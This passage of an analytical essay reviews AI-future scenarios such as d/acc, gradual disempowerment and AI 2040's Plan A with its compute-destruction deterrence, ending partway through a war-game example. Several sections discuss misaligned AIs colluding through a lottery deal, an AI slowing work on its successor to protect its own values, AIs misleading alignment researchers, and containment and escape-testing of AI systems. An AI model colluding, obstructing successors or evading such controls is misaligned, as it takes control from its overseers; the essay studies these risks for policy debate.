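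The first two premises expose a gap in *AI 2027*. The third is weaker, because a technology can exist without being in friendly hands. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. But that second AI needs its own factories, permission to enter the buildings, and owners or aims that make it want to help. Buterin recognises much of this. His defences work only if the leading AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack all their systems at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to resist. These conditions require power to be fairly widely distributed already, so his defences could protect a plural world for a long time but could not easily restore one that has been lost.

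His policy advice follows from this. He regards one AI hegemon as a danger even if its makers think they have aligned it, because other people would have no countermeasures if the makers were wrong. He therefore opposes both the race to beat China and blanket hostility to open models, and favours public AI projects. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". But he does not think that publishing frontier AI is enough reason to speed it up. He thinks superintelligence in 30 years would be safer than in 10, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow it down. He considers military projects the main source of risk, and they would push for exemptions from such a treaty.

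### Bargaining through AI agents

Even people who can defend themselves will disagree about noise, land, jobs and pollution. Séb Krier, who objected to the storytelling method of Plan A, has suggested that personal AI agents could bargain over such conflicts on their owners' behalf. Agents could make negotiation between thousands of people almost free. It is now too slow and expensive for most disputes, so people leave them to regulators or put up with the nuisance.

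The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. If property rights are clear and bargaining is cheap enough, people can reach an efficient outcome without a government's help. Suppose a data centre keeps 1,000 households awake, each would pay $30 for quiet, and insulation costs $20,000. Together the households would pay up to $30,000, which is enough to cover the insulation. But if negotiating costs each of them $20 in time and trouble, they have only $10,000 left to offer and the deal fails. It becomes possible if AI agents can negotiate for a few cents. Some economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents make tailored agreements of this kind routine. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a small part of this vision, testing whether self-interested AI agents can negotiate contracts, in formal or ordinary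 language, that let them cooperate when they trade several resources.

Even when negotiating is easy, each household is tempted to let others pay. It gets a quiet night whether or not it contributes, so an agent that serves its owner well will try to avoid contributing. This hardly matters between two neighbours, but it can prevent a deal among a thousand.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies the problem to automation. Suppose each of 100 firms can save $10 million by replacing its staff with AI. Each firm's dismissed workers then spend less, which costs the 100 firms a total of $20 million in profits, spread evenly among them. The firm that automates bears only $200,000 of that loss, so it gains $9.8 million from automating, whatever the others do. But if all 100 automate, each saves $10 million and loses $20 million. A worker's agent cannot solve this by bargaining with the worker's own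 employer, because nearly all of the harm falls on other firms. The firms could agree among themselves to automate less, but each would do best by staying out while the other 99 signed. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that the obstacle is the firms' incentives, which would remain even if negotiating cost nothing.

A law or a tax could, because firms cannot opt out of it. Krier's bargaining therefore looks more promising for disputes between a few parties with clear rights than for problems that involve a whole economy. It also needs an authority to define those rights and enforce the contracts, and every party needs something to offer. Even an agent that negotiates superbly will get little for an owner who has no property and whose work nobody needs.

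### When attack is cheaper, and when caution is expensive

Defence can succeed even when it costs much more than attack. If cities are together 10,000 times richer than their attackers, they can afford to protect themselves even if protecting every city costs 1,000 times as much as attacking one. This is encouraging when the attackers are terrorists or criminals, but much less so when the attacker is the leading AI company or the AI itself, which may have more resources than all the defenders combined. A d/acc world could therefore be good at stopping small attackers but fail against a large one.

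Speed matters as well as cost. A developer can send a software patch around the world in hours, but somebody has to fit ventilation and sensors building by building. If powerful biological tools become public in March and the sensors are ready in December, people are exposed for nine months however good the sensors are. Open release helps defenders when they can act on it quickly, so it suits computer security better than biology. Buterin accepts that his measures would not stop mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either would give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

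Competition also discourages developers from being cautious. A company that spends three months on safety tests bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people, much as most of the harm from automation falls on other firms. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same pressure wherever firms use AI. They predict that as AI gets better and faster at decisions about investment and supply, firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that hand over control. A plural world needs a common minimum standard to prevent this, but it is unclear who would enforce one in the d/acc pathway. Customers and insurers might punish a careless company after an accident, but they could not do so after a catastrophe.

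### Rival AIs may fight or make a deal

*AI 2027* has only two serious contenders, and their AIs make a secret bargain at the end of the slowdown branch. In *AI-2027 Response*, the blogger Gatlen sketches an alternative with more contenders and less cooperation. Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI remain in the race alongside OpenBrain. They can study its released models and perhaps hire its researchers, and elite engineers are too scarce for any one company to pull far ahead by recruiting. A president would also hesitate to merge the companies, because doing so would anger so many powerful businesses.

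Scott Alexander answers that an intelligence explosion goes so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a huge gap in ability. Gatlen replies that, by the same reasoning, the Chinese company DeepCent should have been eliminated too, yet it stays close to OpenBrain throughout. This is a fair point about consistency, although DeepCent has the Chinese state behind it, which can keep the company's chips out of an American president's reach.

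Gatlen also doubts that AIs would cooperate as easily as they do in *AI 2027*. An AI that has not solved alignment has reason to fear its successor, so Agent-4 might slow down work on Agent-5. And if OpenBrain's Agent-5 is much more intelligent than DeepCent's AI, the weaker one cannot check whether the successor they are building together will share its values. Extracting two sets of values and merging them could take longer than either AI can wait. Gatlen gives a 90.1 per cent chance that this would take Agent-5 more than a year, an estimate based on intuition.

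Instead of fighting, the two AIs might settle for a simpler arrangement, a lottery that deletes one of them. Gatlen supposes that in a fight there would be a 40 per cent chance that Agent-5 wins, a 10 per cent chance that DeepCent's AI wins, and a 50 per cent chance that both are destroyed.

| Outcome | Fight | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
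| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

The lottery doubles each AI's chance of taking control, so both should prefer it. Gatlen points out that they would still need a way to ensure the loser is deleted, and no stronger third party exists to do it. But for humans, if neither AI is aligned, the deal raises the chance that a misaligned AI takes control from 50 to 100 per cent. A fight leaves some chance that neither AI takes control, though people might not survive it.

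Rivalry between AIs therefore protects people only if at least one of the AIs is on people's side or cannot make a binding deal with the others. The technology that would let people's agents sign reliable contracts in Krier's world could also help misaligned AIs to collude. But a weaker AI may keep enough influence over a stronger one to be worth negotiating with. Gatlen suggests that DeepCent's AI could persuade China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres, or persuade the world to shut down both systems.

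### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if defences hold, no AI schemes and every system does what its owner asks. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Workers influence what companies produce by spending their wages. A government that depends on its people's taxes and work has to keep them at least moderately content.

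If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes become less effective, people lose the wages they spend, and governments can fund themselves by taxing AI companies. These losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to slow the replacement. Aligning each AI with its owner's intentions does not solve this, because the owners are under pressure to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

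They distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can no longer afford necessities. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but their share of economic power shrinks. For example, if human incomes grow by 5 per cent a year and the whole economy by 30 per cent, people are about 63 per cent richer after ten years, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 12 per cent of what it was. This can happen without anyone feeling poor, which makes it hard to organise against.

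*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a future to oil states, whose governments earn money without their citizens' labour and so have less reason to look after them. The paper overstates the comparison when it describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as desperately poor. Both countries spend generously on their citizens while giving them little say in government, which looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway, which was a firmly established democracy before it found oil, has remained one and kept its oil wealth. That supports the paper's practical conclusion that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose their reason to look after their citizens.

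The process could begin before any AI replaces a whole worker. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient, they will win business, and if their human members defer to the AI's judgement, their output will gradually stop reflecting what people value. No company would have to decide to remove humans from control, because every team would still include a human.

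People depend on power grids and doctors without having lost control of society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, a Tool AI world with dividend funds could be safe even if few people work. A fund that keeps a fixed share of the AI companies grows with them, so its members do not fall behind, unlike in the example above. Whether they keep any influence depends on who votes with the fund's shares and whether a government can cancel the dividend.

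Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios are too smooth, because every feedback loop makes matters worse while the public looks on. People have fought back in the past. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers drew public attention to their demands on AI by striking in 2023. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so the European Union might cushion job losses, or the Chinese Communist Party restrict the technology, while America presses ahead.

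He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, possibly before anyone has built it. If enough people believe that AI is about to take their jobs or their freedom, they may force governments to restrict it, preventing what they predicted. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost out. The conflict could stop AI, change who controls it, or strengthen the existing order if the government crushes the protests.

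Jedlička is right that scenario writers should include resistance, and a hopeful branch could use it to explain why a government changes course. But his examples also show the limits of resistance. He admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers no longer need workers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have work to withhold and soldiers and police are still human. A later revolt would need allies among the AIs or their owners. Jedlička does not say how likely each branch is, and he acknowledges that societies that escaped past technological traps may simply have been lucky.

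### How long a plural world can last

A world of many independent actors counts as a pluralistic ending only if no temporary leader can turn its lead into permanent control and the AIs cannot take permanent control together. Their existence at one date is not enough, because a world where 20 companies have similar AI in 2029 may have one ruler in 2031.

Much depends on whether AI progress accelerates. In the simple growth model of an intelligence explosion, the growth rate of AI technology is proportional to A^k, where A is its level and k = λ − β. We can compare a leader with a follower on the same path, L months behind.

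- If k is zero, technology doubles at a steady pace and the ratio between the two stays the same. With a six-month lag and a doubling time of six months, the follower always has half the leader's level.
- If k is negative, growth fades and the follower draws closer to the leader in relative terms.
- If k is positive, the ratio is (1 + L/r)^(1/k), where r is the number of months left before growth in the model becomes infinite.

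Limits on chips and energy would take effect before that last point, but the formula shows how a small lead can grow. With k = 0.5 and a constant lag of three months, the leader is about 1.6 times ahead when r is 12, 4 times ahead when r is 3, and 16 times ahead when r is 1. This is Alexander's argument in mathematical form, and it is the case in which pluralism is most likely to be a brief stage. Buterin would agree about the danger, since he thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

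A big lead still has to last long enough to be useful. If the leader needs eight months to disable its rivals' weapons, data centres and factories, and the rivals reach its present level in three, they may have working countermeasures before it finishes. They will not if the leader needs only two months. Publication, open models and staff who change jobs help rivals catch up sooner. Secrecy slows them down, and so does a government that takes over its leading company's competitors. Widespread defences lengthen the time that a leader needs. Most d/acc policies affect either how quickly rivals catch up or how long the leader needs, which is a better reason to support them than the hope that attack and defence will balance naturally.

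AI has progressed faster so far than Buterin assumed. In July 2025 he wrote that the length of tasks AI could do alone was doubling about every seven months, and that if this continued, AIs could work for the equivalent of a human career by the mid-2030s. The METR measurements that GO-Science reports, which reached 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling about every three months. At that pace, AIs would be able to do tasks as long as a career of 80,000 working hours around the middle of 2029. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, and software tasks are only one part of AI. But Buterin says his arguments become more compelling the longer the timelines are, so faster progress weakens them by leaving less time to put sensors in buildings, secure old computers and give people assistants that they can trust.

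Slower progress gives defenders and regulators time, but it also favours gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a leader or an intelligence explosion. A plural world that lasts for decades would need to ensure that people's income and votes don't depend on the goodwill of the AI's owners. If progress is fast, it would also need a limit on how far any developer can go, which is why Aguirre wants governments to close the gates and Buterin wants a treaty on advanced hardware. Neither limit can work unless someone has the power to enforce it on the strongest developers.

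## A mixed ending: AI 2040's Plan A

In *AI 2040*, two rival governments have the power to enforce a limit, and each can wreck the other's data centres. Dozens of companies compete below that limit. No other published scenario combines central control with pluralism in as much detail. Whether the combination would last depends largely on how the two governments behave when one cheats.

### Five plans for 2029

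The story begins with AI companies on course to build superintelligence in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's launch announcement. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI is the main issue in the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans. AI 2040 doesn't say who wins, only that the winner carries out one of the plans. Kokotajlo described the five to Lawfare, from fastest to slowest.

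| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as it can | No |
| C | Slows down a little for safety, but stays ahead of China | No |
| B | Slows down, and also slows China against its will, through export controls, cyber sabotage or military strikes | No |
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI gradually and in the open | Yes |
| S | Agrees with China to shut down frontier development | Yes |

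Plan C allows only a short delay. Kokotajlo put the American lead at about six months in August 2026, so a president who wanted to keep it could spend a few months at most on safety. Zvi says Plan C roughly matches *AI 2027*, with a bit more awareness of the danger, and that the world is mostly still on Plan D. Plan B would gain more time, but China might treat the harsher measures as acts of war.

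Kokotajlo admits that the list leaves out some options, such as America slowing its own companies and hoping that China does the same. He also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he recommends regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too.

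### From the deal to the handover

The president in the story chooses Plan A in 2029, and China agrees. The two governments start with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all in countries that Washington or Beijing can influence. The governments tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then look for the chips already sold. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. AI 2040 estimates that this search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The governments move the chips they find into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

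Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the new data centres are of two kinds. Some only serve customers, and slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training. Companies use the others to train models and run experiments, and they have to publish everything they do there, including their methods. They don't publish the trained models, because criminals could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and a hidden project could use one to catch up.

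Publication lets scientists anywhere look for dangerous practices and makes it harder for a company to give its AI a secret loyalty. It also helps companies in other countries reach the frontier, and it weakens the motive to race, since a company that must share a discovery gains little from making it first.

In Plan A, companies resume building more capable AI in the early 2030s. The US and Chinese governments jointly raise the limit on how capable it can be, and people everywhere can use the resulting systems. The governments try to ensure that most of the improvement comes from additional compute, because they can count chips but can't stop ideas from spreading.

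The economy soon grows by about 85 per cent a year. At such speeds, a difference in growth rates could itself upset the balance of power. If America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in a decade ((2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3). The countries therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and limit growth to one doubling a year. In Alexander's account, the citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for steep deflation.

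Zvi thinks the economic forecasts are too optimistic, but that the plan would survive much slower growth. The inspections probably would survive it, but political support for the plan might not, because a smaller dividend would leave governments with less to offer people who lose their jobs.

In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, which is then at about the level of the best human experts. They don't assume these systems are loyal. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers also create misaligned AIs on purpose, under strict controls, to find out whether they could escape. If one makes progress towards escaping, the plan is to bargain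 with it before treating it as an enemy.

Meanwhile, billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, researchers are confident enough for governments to go ahead with the handover, and superintelligence follows. The pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved.

Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten why the plan doesn't go slower. Arms treaties tend to collapse: the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. As chips and methods improve, a dangerous AI may eventually need no more hardware than a university laboratory has, which inspectors could not reliably find. These are good reasons to finish within a decade or two, but alignment may take longer than the deal can last. Kokotajlo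 told Rodriguez that a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

### Many builders under two governments

Plan A spreads AI development widely across countries. According to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, America's share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent and other countries' from 12 to 45 per cent.

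Control over AI's limits is much more concentrated. Each country regulates its own companies and there is no global regulator, but only the US and Chinese governments set the shared limit and have a way ready to destroy each other's data centres. India could have a leading AI company and a share of the new wealth, yet be unable to stop either government from breaking the deal. Plan A is therefore control-heavy on limits, and its market is pluralistic only for as long as those two governments allow it.

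The two governments' distrust of each other gives everyone else some protection, because neither can easily use the system against the world without the other noticing. Public research also helps. Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court couldn't judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally without knowing how the systems had been trained, and under Plan A it would know. But the Court would still need the president to obey its ruling, and neither distrust nor public research would help much if the two governments decided to rule together.

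Privacy is another weak point. Inspection equipment would give governments physical access to most of the computers that run AI, which people would be using for nearly everything by the 2030s. Kokotajlo says that customers' conversations would be as private as they are now, but the plan limits the service that keeps no record of customers' requests to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that protection. One of the plan's authors has replied that it would still work with far more private use, and even without its ban on new open-weight models, although he expected that lifting the ban would eventually let terrorists engineer pandemics.

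### The threat to destroy compute

Proposals to deter an AI race through destruction are older than Plan A. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since sabotage is relatively easy, no state could expect to finish such a project undisturbed. This deterrence doesn't need a treaty, though it would be safer if governments made clear in advance what they would do at each stage of a crisis.

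Plan A uses a version called *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which the two countries agree to make their own new data centres easy to destroy. Each gives the other access to kill switches. The chips also stop working unless they regularly receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country.

The countries add a cruder safeguard in case somebody disables the electronics. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could quickly seize the other's sites, so the owners would probably destroy their chips first. Each country keeps as much compute as it had before the deal in "cold storage", safe from this threat. Destroying the rest should therefore leave both countries with roughly the compute they had in 2029.

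Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was a fail-safe, and that the plan could do without it but would be riskier. He argued that if the deal broke down, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway. Kill switches and exposed sites would let them destroy the computers with less danger of a world war.

Making something easy to destroy can also encourage an attack. Friedman points out that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, whereas these data centres are valuable and exposed. A government that expected to lose its own might seize or destroy the other side's first, perhaps because of a false alarm. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than sovereign countries. A reader quoted by Zvi could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because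 Canada was a soft target. Zvi doubts that getting them to agree would be especially hard if Canada profited enough.

### Dry tinder

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. The deal holds back software progress at the brink of an intelligence explosion while companies keep adding compute. If the deal failed, the explosion would start with far more hardware than if nobody had signed it.

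In the plan's supplements, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, in each of the three years from the start of 2030, so it is roughly 100 times larger (10^2.1) by the start of 2033. It grows at the same rate for one more year and then by a factor of about 10^0.2, or 1.6, a year for six years, which multiplies it by roughly 100 again (10^1.9). By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as when the pause began.

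If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion *f* times faster, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 365 ÷ *f*² days in 2033 and 365 ÷ *f*⁴ days in 2040. Forethought cites an estimate by the plan's authors that *f* is about 5. In July 2026, Larsen gave their best guess as 6, with an 80 per cent chance that it lay between 3.5 and 8. Kokotajlo told Lawfare the next month that it was something like 3.

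| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

A small disagreement about *f* makes a large difference by 2040 because it compounds over four tenfold increases in compute. Governments have a weekend to react if *f* is 3.5, but only a couple of hours if it is 8. Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. His group made the estimate to work out how much a tenfold *cut* in compute would slow an explosion, so applying it to four successive increases extrapolates far beyond its original use.

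The shortest times are also hard to believe because extra chips can't shorten every step. Suppose 30 days of the original year are spent on experiments and tests that must run one after another at a fixed speed. With *f* at 5, the explosion would take about 43 days in 2033 (335 ÷ 25 + 30) and just over 30 in 2040. A month is much better than an afternoon, but it's still very little time for two governments to detect a secret project, agree on what it means and act.

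Software progress adds to the danger. Under the deal, companies publish new methods, including those that governments consider too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once, and might then need less than a year's worth of research to reach superintelligence. The danger also grows as more companies and countries acquire enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Any of them might start one in secret, and each has a reason to go first if it fears that another is about to.

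How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would have happened without it. Davidson notes that if an explosion in 2030 was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly increase the risk. But if a lack of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the deal might create the danger it was meant to prevent.

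The danger depends on how much researchers know about alignment as well as on speed. In the story, they learn a great deal during the 2030s, so an explosion in 2039 might be safer than a slower one in 2030. A collapse in 2033 looks like the worst case, because compute has already grown 100-fold and researchers have had only three years to work on alignment.

### Destroy or race

Compute destruction is the plan's main answer to dry tinder, and it has to work quickly. Suppose inspectors need two days to detect a breach and leaders need one more to respond. If *f* is 5, those three days are enough for a fifth of the explosion in 2033, and for all of it in 2040 if compute is the only limit on speed. Even a partial explosion might let the cheat copy its new models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. It might also use millions of expert-level AIs to find weaknesses in the inspection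 equipment, or send troops to defend its sites.

The other country also has to be willing to act. Suppose China discovers that America is running a secret intelligence explosion. Davidson sets out its choice roughly as follows:

- **Destroy.** China destroys the American data centres, and America destroys the Chinese ones.
- **Race.** China starts its own explosion, and both countries keep their data centres.

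Destroying computers would not be enough, because robots and chip factories could quickly replace them. Plan A therefore makes the factories and robots easy to destroy too, and by the middle of the decade these make up most of the physical economy. Davidson expects a government to face enormous pressure not to carry out the destruction. He notes that the chip company Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls when much less money was at stake.

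Destruction would not help China win either. America might already have saved its latest models elsewhere, and it has ten times China's share of the compute in cold storage (80 per cent against 8), compared with less than twice China's share while the deal lasts (35 against 20). China would wreck its own economy and end up further behind. It would do so only if its leaders were convinced that a fast explosion was likely to end in an AI takeover.

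For China's leaders, destruction is worthwhile only if *q* × *d* × *C* is greater than *L*, where *q* is the probability that the breach is real, *d* is the amount by which destruction would reduce the chance of catastrophe if it is, *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, and *L* is the harm from losing the new economy. If they think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the new economy, *q* × *d* has to exceed 0.1. If they are certain of the breach, destruction therefore has to cut the risk by more than 10 percentage points. If they think the breach is only 30 per cent likely to be real, destruction has to cut the risk by more than 33 points in the case where it is.

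Leaders who think a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad would act on much weaker evidence, and their threshold would be about 3 points even for the doubtful alarm. The threat is therefore believable while both countries have leaders who greatly fear AI, but it may stop being believable after an election.

Plan A compares poorly with nuclear deterrence, which works because each side fears retaliation if it strikes first. Under Plan A, the country that has kept the deal must strike first and suffer the retaliation, so the same fear discourages it from acting against a cheat. Radar can also show that missiles are on their way, but a breach of an AI treaty may look like an odd pattern of computer use that experts disagree about.

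America might be more willing to act, but for a worse reason. Mutual destruction of compute would greatly shrink the world's total but raise America's share from 35 to 80 per cent. A president who cared more about America's lead than its wealth could find that attractive and use a doubtful alarm as an excuse to act. China would know this when deciding whether to sign.

Davidson suggests some repairs. Countries could keep their own armed forces away from their data centres, and AIs everywhere could refuse to look for flaws in the inspection system. As compute builds up, governments could also let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would make a false alarm as dangerous as a missed one, and it would give AIs the power to destroy much of the world economy years before people in the story trust them with nuclear weapons.

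A third power would complicate this. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres would have to be within America's reach and some within China's. America could not destroy all of them alone, so it would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Europe and China could then plan an intelligence explosion together that America could not stop.

### Disputes, ignored warnings and a stronger China

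The deal has detailed rules for monitoring compute and for destroying it, but very few for the steps in between, such as settling disputes. For example, an Indian company might publish training data that it says will make its AI more pleasant to use. India's regulator might approve the data while American scientists suspect that it also makes the AI more intelligent. In *AI 2040*, countries ban a practice if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Critics doubt that a government would make its economy vulnerable to a rival without first agreeing on a better way to settle such disputes. But a formal vote would be hard to design, because neither the US nor China wants to lose one, and both might reject a third country's casting vote.

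One of the plan's authors has answered that the group debated how much structure to propose, decided on very little, and would welcome a better design. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he expects the deal to resemble American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, more than a treaty that governments sign and then carry out separately. The two allies did coordinate closely despite distrusting and spying on each other, but they had a common enemy whose attacks nobody could deny, and they fell out soon after defeating it. Plan A needs the cooperation to last more than ten years against a danger that, if all goes well, never appears.

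*AI 2040* includes alternative branches in which the inspections work but officials don't heed the warnings. Regulators defer to the companies, or they want the project to succeed and so approve a flawed argument that a system is safe. In another branch, a leader pushes ahead and dares the rest of the world to object.

Plan A's remedy is again to publish the research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that regulators are few, may lack expertise and can be captured by the companies they oversee. If the research is public, independent scientists can reach their own conclusions, and people can see whether a regulator is punishing one company for what it allows another to do. This should make warnings harder to suppress. But billions of AIs will be producing research that outsiders can read only with the help of other AIs, and a scientist who finds a fault still has to persuade the same officials to act.

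Davidson's other large worry is that Plan A strengthens China. China's share of compute rises from 8 to 20 per cent, and it can read every method that American companies discover. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed anything, China would be much more likely to win the race than it is today, especially given its industrial strength. If both sides destroyed their new compute, China would lose the chips but keep the methods, and probably the knowledge of how to make advanced chips. He fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a single global dictator.

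Plan A has helping other countries to catch up as one of its main aims. Kokotajlo argues that even several leading companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all. He and Davidson both worry about one person controlling the most powerful AI, but they disagree about which route to that outcome is more likely. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall, and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. An American president may be less sympathetic, since America would have to give up its tenfold advantage in compute.

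### Limiting chips, or stopping altogether

Davidson would instead begin by banning new AI chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. That would leave much less compute to fuel a sudden advance. But improving software may be a more dangerous way to make AI stronger than adding chips. Companies with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, while companies with little would be more tempted to use smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. Hidden projects could also get hold of leaked software more easily than a data centre. Davidson replies that somebody will have to learn to align the unreadable systems eventually.

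He isn't sure which approach is safer, and his best argument for starting with software is that governments could reverse the decision later. If unreadable models turned out to be untrustworthy, governments could allow more chips. If they began with chips and then found that nobody could destroy a data centre in time, they would have to demolish much of a booming economy to go back.

Larsen thinks a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute would be easier to enforce. He also suggests a treaty to limit or reduce stocks of chips, as past agreements did with weapons. His group estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about six years (between three and a half and eight). Governments would then have years to respond if the deal collapsed, while Plan A might leave them days.

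Plan S goes further and stops frontier development for at least a few years, like the enforced halt that MIRI has drafted. It creates the least tinder but, like any halt, it lets a hidden project gain on everyone who has stopped. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of the chips that existed in 2029 would fall far behind, because by 2040 the open projects would have 10,000 times the 2029 total compute. The hidden project would then have less than two millionths as much as they do. One of Plan A's authors raised this objection even to a version of the halt in which governments dismantle the whole chip industry, though he thought that version might be as good as Plan A or better.

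| | Plan A | Plan A with limits on chips | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 | Stays roughly level | Stays level or shrinks |
| Software | Mostly held back | Improves slowly | Stops, except in secret |
| If the deal collapses | A very fast explosion, unless the threat of destruction is carried out | A slower explosion with better software | The old race resumes |
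| Hidden projects | Fall far behind | May steal new software | Slowly gain on everyone |

Supporters of Plan A and Plan S disagree about how long a deal could last and whether more capable AI would help researchers with alignment. Plan A uses the time better if the deal is likely to collapse within ten years and human-level AIs are useful and safe to work with. Stopping, as Plan S proposes, is wiser if the deal is stable or such AIs are likely to mislead the people who rely on them.

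Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, holds the second view of the AIs. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he predicts that people who work with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He still calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. The switch would be easiest in the first few years, before most people depended on a dividend funded by the data centres that governments would have to turn off.

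## War games: letting players produce the ending

Plan A's threat to destroy data centres works only if a government that catches its rival cheating is willing to carry it out. In a written scenario, the same few people decide how the cheating government behaves and how its rival responds. In a *war game*, or tabletop exercise, different people play the governments, companies or AIs, and their choices produce the story.

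*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) traces war games to late 18th-century Prussia, where they taught military strategy. Role play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, the parties are in conflict, nobody has a full list of the options, and large changes are likely. The race to build advanced AI has all these features.

### One turn of a game

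Avin and colleagues describe an early version of Intelligence Rising, a game about the politics of advanced AI. The account in *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), begins with free-form role play in 2018. Players could take the role of almost anyone powerful and try almost anything, and an expert facilitator decided what happened. The designers later fixed the roles, resources and technologies and wrote rules for deciding the results of actions.

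One structured version has eight players, with two leading each of four organisations: the American government, the Chinese government, the American company Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent. Each player gets one sheet describing their character and another describing their organisation. The example turn below follows the game's steps, but its choices and odds are invented.

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world. Unemployment is rising, and Tencent has released a popular AI assistant.
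2. Everyone negotiates. The American president asks Alphabet to share its research with the Pentagon, and Alphabet agrees. It also promises Tencent that it will cooperate on safety.
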